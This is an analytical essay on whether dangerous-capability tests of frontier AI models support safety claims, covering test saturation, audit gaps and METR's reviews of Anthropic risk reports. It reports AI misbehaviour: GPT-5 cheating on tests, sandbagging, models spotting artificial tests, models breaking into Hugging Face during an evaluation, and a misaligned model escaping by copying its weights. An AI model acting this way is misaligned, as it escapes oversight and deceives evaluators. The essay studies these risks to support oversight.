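Another approach is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review what GPT-5 wrote while working through its tests. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its results weren't misleading. A score alone could not have provided this evidence against sandbagging. But this approach depends on models remaining easy to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill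 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Tests that models outgrow

For a while, developers could avoid many of these problems because their models did badly even on easy tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* uses the term safety through incompetence for the resulting argument that such weak models couldn't do much harm.

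The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities stopped working as models approached the maximum scores on tests, which researchers call saturation. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, came out in 2023, and models reached human-level performance within a year. Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops safety tests, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In biology they began to fail in 2025, when several companies added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

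Saturation also makes it hard to tell strong models apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human roughly 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it could only roughly guess how long many of those would take a human. If a policy had required new safeguards at 40 hours, this result could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

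METR was still having trouble measuring capabilities in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Automating AI research is one of the dangerous capabilities that safety frameworks are supposed to track, so the tests are becoming less precise when their results matter more.

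Once a company can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause harm, it has to show that its safeguards would prevent that harm. Redwood's control evaluations assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards. Human testers, often with AI assistance, devise strategies the model might use and test whether it can carry them out. For a strong model, this is a better test than asking whether it is capable of harm, but evaluators still need to establish an upper bound, this time on how well the model can evade its safeguards.

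### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, who work at Lexsi Labs, apply a similar argument to laws and official guidelines. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence implicitly requires and the access that independent checkers can actually get. They measure both on a five-level scale:

1. Querying the model and observing its answers
2. Reading the developer's documentation
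3. Partial access to the model's internals
4. Full access to its weights, training data and training process
5. Access through the state's legal powers

Seth and Sankarapu's inventory has 21 entries, of which 17 are national or international measures adopted after 2019. The other four are an OECD recommendation from 2019, a United Nations resolution, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the companies' own safety frameworks. They judge entries against the highest level of access routinely available to outside evaluators under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An entry is green if that access is enough, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that independent checkers don't yet have at scale. Sixteen entries are amber and three are red. Singapore's testing program is part green and part amber, and the United Nations resolution has no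 color.

These ratings involve a lot of judgment. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They list SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act as requiring the same kinds of access, yet rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. They report four red entries in their text but show three in their table, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They also say SB 53 dropped civil penalties, although the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

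Seth and Sankarapu's red rating for SB 53 doesn't follow from their definition. The law accepts developers' own reports as evidence, and outsiders can read those. They rate it red because they think the reports can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, which they treat as an implicit requirement of the law. But SB 53 asks developers for risk assessments, not for proof of this.

The inventory is weak evidence that laws require impossible proof, but better evidence that readers could mistake a published assessment for proof. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Such a claim may still be true. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what tests can establish, and to set different standards of evidence for narrow abilities and for hidden properties.

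### Claims that tests can support

Evaluators can support many safety claims without establishing an upper bound on everything a model can do. To assess misuse, they only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Evaluators can work with a version that has no safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. If a well-equipped team with those advantages can't get useful help with a weapon, an amateur without them probably can't either.

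Evaluators lose their advantage over attackers if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators did. The advantage may also be too small against a government with secret expertise. Barnett and Thiergart thought current tests were very likely to miss important threats or underrate models, so they believed evaluators had yet to meet the standard of outperforming attackers. But that standard is clear, and evaluators can get closer to it with more money and better access. Nobody has an equally clear standard for assessing what a misaligned model might manage on its own.

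Narrow claims are easier still to establish, such as how often a model succeeds on specified tasks under specified conditions. Seth and Sankarapu consider Singapore's program the best example in their inventory because it mostly makes claims of this kind, such as how robust a system is to particular inputs. Some defenders of testing want to build broader safety cases from probabilistic evidence, as aviation does. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas frontier AI doesn't yet have comparable limits.

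Better access can improve the chances of verifying even broad claims. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. If methods like this worked as well on models that were trying to hide their abilities, a negative result would be much stronger evidence that a model lacked those abilities. But Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability isn't mature enough to solve the problem alone, and independent checkers rarely get the access these methods need.

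Greater access doesn't always make the evidence clear or public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

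## Testing that could not have changed the conclusion

When test results have several plausible interpretations, the company that wants to release the model usually gets to choose one. Some critics suspect that companies choose their conclusion before running the tests, a practice these critics call measurement theater. The check is whether the company would have reached the same conclusion whatever the tests had found. If so, the testing contributed nothing to the decision, even if every number in the report is accurate.

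Honest testing can be weak without being theater. One example is Meta's CyberSecEval 2, on which better scaffolding sharply raised scores. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) writes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Meta's model did lack dangerous hacking abilities, but that Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled them out. Still, Meta's argument depended on the scores, so other researchers could refute it by rerunning the tests. Fraud requires deception, as when Volkswagen installed software that recognized emissions tests and cut a car's pollution only during them.

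OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model comes closer to what critics call theater. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ran four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It said that the first was "reaching saturation", and on the other three o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It didn't say what score would have put o3 over the threshold, and it is hard to see what score could have when o3 was already performing at or above the level of experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it didn't publish, but readers of the report couldn't know whether it did.

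### How companies get from a score to "safe"

A test result can't count against a model if nobody has said what a bad result would be. Stelling and colleagues found this problem throughout the twelve safety frameworks they scored. In the area that covers thresholds, one of four, the median score was 17%. A company that adopted the best practice of all twelve would still score only 39% in that area, compared with 75% in governance. The scores are partly subjective, so the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each of the 780 for readers to check.

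Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so they might not have to act on a worrying result if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model.

Testers also make many choices that affect the score, and they may know which result their company would prefer. Stein-Perlman reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at each AI research task. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, because it expected that a developer could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. Such a model usually fails a single attempt, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI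 research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The correction made DeepMind's model look more capable, so companies don't always make the choice that suits them, but the original score would have badly misled anyone who relied on it.

Companies often didn't explain how a test score supported their claim of safety. When Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, it mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic had said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said that they scored below the threshold on the same benchmark but didn't mention the earlier warning. Gemini's scores on hacking tests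 were low enough to suggest that DeepMind's conclusion was right, but DeepMind still didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. Stein-Perlman thought that companies should find it easy to explain how they interpret their results, unlike improving their elicitation or submitting to real accountability.

By 2026, Anthropic was explaining much more of its reasoning, but a lot of it still came down to judgment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case on misalignment from claims such as that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that catastrophic harm from one kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company gives evidence for each claim and lists ways it could be wrong, but it is hard to name an observation that would contradict "somewhat likely". Companies can't avoid using judgment, since no test can yet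 establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, but they could say in advance what would change that judgment.

### An earlier call for harder tests

In a 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti made a similar complaint and argued that dangerous capability tests should be harder. A developer could treat a model's failure on a test as reassuring, but if the model passed, skeptics could reply that the test was much easier than making a weapon, and the developer would move on to a harder one. Righetti worried that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while many decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

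Righetti suggested working backward from a test that would convince people. He had in mind an uplift study in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a laboratory no better than one in a garage. Experts and officials would agree beforehand on which results would justify action. Righetti recognized that agreeing would be hard, since one person might find a 5% success rate alarming and another might want to see 50%. In a second essay that year, he argued that OpenAI's tests didn't clearly establish its claim that o1-preview couldn't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons.

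He was partly right. The tests did become too easy for the models, but companies added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for a trial as demanding as his, and Anthropic's own randomized trial was largely inconclusive. His proposal to agree on the response in advance now looks more important than the difficulty of the test, because without an agreement people can explain away the result of an expensive laboratory trial as easily as a quiz score.

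### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about whether tests support a company's conclusions comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic could have vetoed each of the three reviews described here, but it let METR publish them all. It also let METR announce the first two while they were under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto of either one.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Before publication, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

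METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two main objections. The first was about the alignment tests. Opus 4.6 might have recognized them as artificial, and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how this affected the model's behavior. Anthropic also hadn't said how much misbehavior, or what kind, would count as evidence that the model had dangerous goals. The second objection was that the report provided very little evidence of an upper bound on what the model could do by itself. METR was more optimistic about this than Barnett and Thiergart, and believed that researchers could still design tests to establish an upper bound for current models.

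Anthropic's evidence on that point came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considered the claim that Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company asked employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

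The lowest answer employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen it, each might have thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, so even that result couldn't have supported Anthropic's conclusion. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

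Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five, but not the others, to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original version of the review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, because Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers, the follow-up could reduce the number of those answers but not increase it.

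METR found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. It had seen additional private material under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Most of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, and some of it existed only because of the release.

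*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

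Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk. This nearly meets the definition of measurement theater, because a company whose methods can't detect higher risk will report low risk even when risk is higher. The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

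### Days instead of weeks

METR spent about seven weeks preparing its May review of a model that was already public. Outside testers often have much less time to examine a model before release. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Developers often gave them a single connection to the model, which they shared with other testers, and limited how many requests they could send. The testers quickly used up their requests and couldn't run large or thorough tests before the release.

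Cost also limits testing. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought that the short deadlines, limited access and high costs all resulted from a system in which companies choose whether to let outsiders test their models.

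A few days of testing may be enough to find an obvious danger, so hurried testing isn't necessarily for show. But a tester who finds nothing after a small amount of testing has learned very little. If the company has already set a release date and treats that result as reassurance, the outside test had little chance of changing the decision.

### How much openness proves

Defenders can reply that outsiders know about these flaws only because companies published their reports and let reviewers criticize them. A company that tested only for show would have little reason to give METR private evidence and let it say publicly that the evidence was inadequate.

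Anthropic also changed its reports in response to criticism. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report in March, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic should state more clearly and testably which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The company's August report went further by disclosing embarrassing facts about its own conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behavior.

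Anthropic's conclusions have changed as well. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised an estimate for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Neither estimate rose above "low", and the classifier gap was a failed safeguard rather than a capability test result. Even so, a company determined to reach the same conclusion whatever it found wouldn't have made these changes.

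This is a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic is putting on a show. But it doesn't justify the staff survey, because sincere people can also rely on a measurement that couldn't have supported their conclusion. It also doesn't mean that the public sees enough to judge for itself. In October, after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

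The reply is much weaker for the rest of the industry. All three of these reviews concern Anthropic, whose safety framework scored highest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Most developers publish less, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted basic facts such as how much access the evaluators had and whether they had conflicts of interest. Critics have found more faults in Anthropic's testing partly because they can see more of it, so a developer that has drawn less criticism may have published too little for anyone to find the same problems.

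## Whether tests give enough warning

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model needs time to respond. It may have to build new filters, tighten its security or delay a release, and meanwhile its own researchers and its rivals keep working on stronger models. Premise 3 of the case for evaluations is that the results arrive early enough for the developer to take these steps.

### Calculating warning time

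Safety frameworks try to gain time by testing for precursor capabilities. The developer's warning time is whatever is left once it has found the precursor and put its safeguards in place:

warning time = gap − interval between tests − time to run the tests − time to respond

The gap is the time between when a test could first detect the precursor and when the dangerous capability arrives. The formula subtracts the whole interval between tests because the precursor may appear just after one test and go undetected until the next. If the result is negative, the dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards do.

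As an invented example, suppose a model's ability has to double three times to get from the precursor to the dangerous capability, and each doubling takes four months. The gap is then 12 months. If a developer tests every three months, takes one month to run the tests and needs six months to build safeguards, it has two months to spare. If each doubling takes only two months, the gap shrinks to six months and the safeguards are four months late. Testing constantly would remove the three-month interval, but the safeguards would still be one month late.

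Some real measures of AI progress have sped up by nearly this much. METR used to estimate that models' time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, they were growing about tenfold a year by then, or doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Three doublings would take 21 months at the old pace and about 11 at the new one. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the warning time would fall from 11 months to less than one. Time horizons don't measure danger, though, and the same analysis predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

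Developers also have reasons not to test more often. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company originally planned comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter schedule had forced teams to test frequently instead of thoroughly. Thorough tests miss less, but with more time between them, a precursor to a dangerous capability may go unnoticed for longer.

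Running the tests takes time too. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release to assess its research abilities. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Sometimes evaluators must write new tests first. The Decoder reports that when an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached the top of METR's range, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would have taken a human 16 hours or longer, so METR gave no precise estimates above that length.

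### When the precursor gives no warning

The calculation assumes that a precursor appears first and that testers recognize it. In one of the three cases Barnett and Thiergart describe, the one safety frameworks rely on, testers find the precursor early and the developer has safeguards ready before the dangerous capability appears. In another, the gap is smaller than expected, and the precursor and the dangerous capability can both appear between two scheduled tests. Testers then find an already dangerous model right after a reassuring test. More frequent tests would help in this case.

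Tests for precursor capabilities would not help if the precursor and the dangerous capability appeared together. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if a third factor caused both. For instance, a new training method might make a model better at every step of a cyberattack at once, so there would be no stage at which it could do only the easy ones. Better elicitation can have the same effect, as it did when new scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting software flaws.

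Companies have tried to allow for sudden jumps in capability with a safety buffer, a margin between the models they test and the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer. It dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic still can't rule out sudden jumps. In its August 2026 risk report, it lists among the limitations of its argument about misalignment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

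Barnett and Thiergart show that a warning isn't guaranteed, but not how often tests will fail to give one. So far, biology has looked more like the case the frameworks rely on. Models did well on written troubleshooting questions while a trial of physical laboratory work still found no significant benefit, and several companies added safeguards in the meantime. One good outcome in biology is weak evidence about hacking or AI research, where a model can do the whole task on a computer, without laboratory work to slow it down.

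### Harm before release

Many rules, including California's, require developers to report on a model's risks by the time they release it. This timing works for misuse by the public, who don't have access to the model before then. Even if a dangerous ability appears suddenly, a thorough test before release can catch it in time, provided that nobody steals the weights first.

Waiting until release to test a model is too late if the model itself might cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a powerful, misaligned model could escape its developer's control during training or internal use, for instance by copying its weights to a server that nobody monitors. A developer that tests only the finished model has already run most of that risk.

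In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller case of harm that occurred before an evaluation had produced a result. Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability. No safeguard that depended on the evaluation's result could have prevented the break-in, because there was no result yet. The testers had to decide how securely to isolate the models before they knew how capable the models were.

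Testing still makes sense, because a model that can break out of a test environment could also cause trouble in ordinary use. But a dangerous capability test needs its own safeguards, strong enough for a model that does much better than anyone expects. If weaker versions of the same model show the precursor, testers could use those results to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. Otherwise they have to guess, and they should err toward stronger safeguards.

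Developers also use new models internally, sometimes without ever releasing them. Anthropic's policy partly covers this. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks. Because the 30 days start at that determination rather than when the company first uses the model, the model could be in use for much longer before the public hears about it. The August risk report does describe a review before internal deployment, which is the right time for one.

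### The threshold for automated AI research

Automated AI research is a hard test of premise 3 because the danger is faster progress. If AI speeds up AI research, every other dangerous capability may arrive sooner, and every gap in the warning-time formula gets shorter. Much of the acceleration also happens inside companies, before release.

In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could automate all of it. METR recommended that the company report more leading indicators, evidence that changes early enough to serve as a warning.

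Anthropic revised its threshold in the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, and either of two conditions meets it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI.

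Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old rate. If models' effective compute (a measure of capability that combines raw computing power and better algorithms) normally grew ninefold a year, a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth, or nine times nine. For the threshold to apply, automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold would not apply if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

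Anthropic's August risk report rated the danger from automated research as "low". By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The private version of the report was less reassuring, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold acceleration. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

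Anthropic's wording changed again that fall, in the prospectus it filed with US securities regulators. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published two assessments on November 5, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. METR published this review almost four months after July 15, and by then it had tested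 a successor, Mythos 5.1.

METR concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

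METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

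Tests of public models alone would have given outsiders a weaker signal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. That argument no longer worked once Anthropic's unreleased models were included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

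On November 6, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She also estimated how much research labor would have to increase for the rate of progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms depend on labor and on computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final estimate was around ten times, though she considered it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff gave a similar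 figure, 12, in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the November 10 filing, in which the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is mostly a forecast. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

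### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop or slow anything down. The July policy links the threshold to a list of company plans, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better attempts to break Anthropic's own safeguards. It also lists much stronger measures for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these measures unilaterally.

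The policy requires delay in two situations, and both depend on competitors. The first is when Anthropic has developed or will "imminently" develop a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It must then match those measures, and delay until it does. Neither commitment applies in a close race with less careful rivals, but Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment in other cases too.

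The policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the automated research threshold, which Williams and Freund called a very high bar in their analysis of the policy's February version. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold based on its expectations, but denied that its newest released model had met it, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts. In the filing, the company promised further reports and said it was still "evaluating the implications".

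### Whether the warning came in time

Anthropic's defenders can argue that the threshold worked. The company meant it to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it declared the threshold met before any catastrophe and before it had a model that could replace its researchers. The words "or expect" let the company act on a forecast instead of waiting for benchmark scores that arrive months after the research behind them.

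A doubled rate of progress also doesn't have to lead to runaway acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models provide more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. METR's report convinced him that the link between capable models and research labor is much stronger than he had thought. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much that labor increases the total research effort, and he became only moderately more confident that automated research would set off an intelligence explosion. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. If computing power runs short, it could take much longer.

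Still, the threshold came late as a warning of acceleration. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice the old rate for a year when the company made its determination. AI may not have been the main cause for all of that year, so the exact date of the crossing is debatable. But Anthropic admitted that it had recognized an acceleration only after the fact. The pace of progress also doubled in the invented example, from four-month to two-month doublings, and the developer lost six months of warning and ended up four months behind.

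Anthropic's task-based tests had saturated, so the company relied on trends, staff judgments and forecasts for the trigger, rather than on a dangerous capability test. Defenders of evaluations could reasonably call this evidence about capability in a broader sense. But it lacks the main advantage of a test, which is that people who disagree can look at the same result. METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it saw.

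### Ways to get more warning

One remedy is to test during training, at fixed steps in capability instead of on fixed dates. Tests then become more frequent when progress speeds up. In the invented example, a developer that tested twice per doubling would test every two months at the slower pace. At the faster pace it would test every month, and its warning time would be minus two months rather than minus four. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly did this, with new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. The current policy schedules risk reports by the calendar, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or riskier.

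Developers could also set thresholds at lower levels of capability. In 2025, Anthropic had a lower AI research threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level work in the field. Its July 2026 policy has only the higher threshold, though the company writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured ones with less demanding safeguards. Early thresholds can cause false alarms. Anthropic's original policy required stricter protections for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but in 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, didn't justify those protections. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more tests and faster preparation, which is a reasonable use for an early threshold as long as the preparation happens.

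Forecasts can provide warning before there is a model to test, but forecasters underestimated this acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A rule that relied on such a forecast would not have taken effect. Forecasts work better as an additional trigger, so that a developer has to act if either the forecast or the observed trend crosses the threshold.

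In the invented example, preparing the response in advance increases the warning time most. If the developer has nearly finished its safeguards before the test and needs one month instead of six to put them in place, the warning time at the faster pace rises from minus four months to plus one. No change in the testing schedule alone could achieve that. But the developer must then pay for most of the safeguards before it has evidence that it needs them, and avoiding that expense was one of the main attractions of if-then commitments.

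## Release decisions that test results have changed

A warning helps only if someone acts on it, which is premise 4 of the case for evaluations. Some critics think nobody does. An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction, wrote on the forum LessWrong that outside evaluations had never forced a company to do anything. As far as the adviser knew, these evaluations had never blocked, delayed or constrained a model before release, let alone during development.

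One way to check whether a test result changed a release decision is to consider whether a different result would have led to a different decision. A company that adds the same filters to every new model isn't responding to its test results, however alarming they are. Responses also vary in how much they burden the developer. It can add safeguards, narrow access, delay the release, refuse to release the model, or stop training.

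| Case | Evidence | Who tested | Who decided | Outcome | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology tests that no longer supported a claim of low risk | Anthropic | Anthropic | Safeguards added | The tests didn't show that the risk was high |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology tests and a cautious reading of them | OpenAI | OpenAI | Safeguards added | OpenAI had started on the safeguards earlier |
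| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access narrowed, general release refused | No written threshold required it |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Hacking and biology abilities of the underlying model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Safeguards added | Unclear what result would have kept it off the market |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 12 to July 1, 2026 | A way around Fable's safeguards | Amazon | Commerce Department | Access withdrawn after release | The government was already in conflict with Anthropic |
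| GPT-5.6, June to July 2026 | Not public | Not public | OpenAI, at the government's request | Access narrowed, general release delayed | No known result explains the request |
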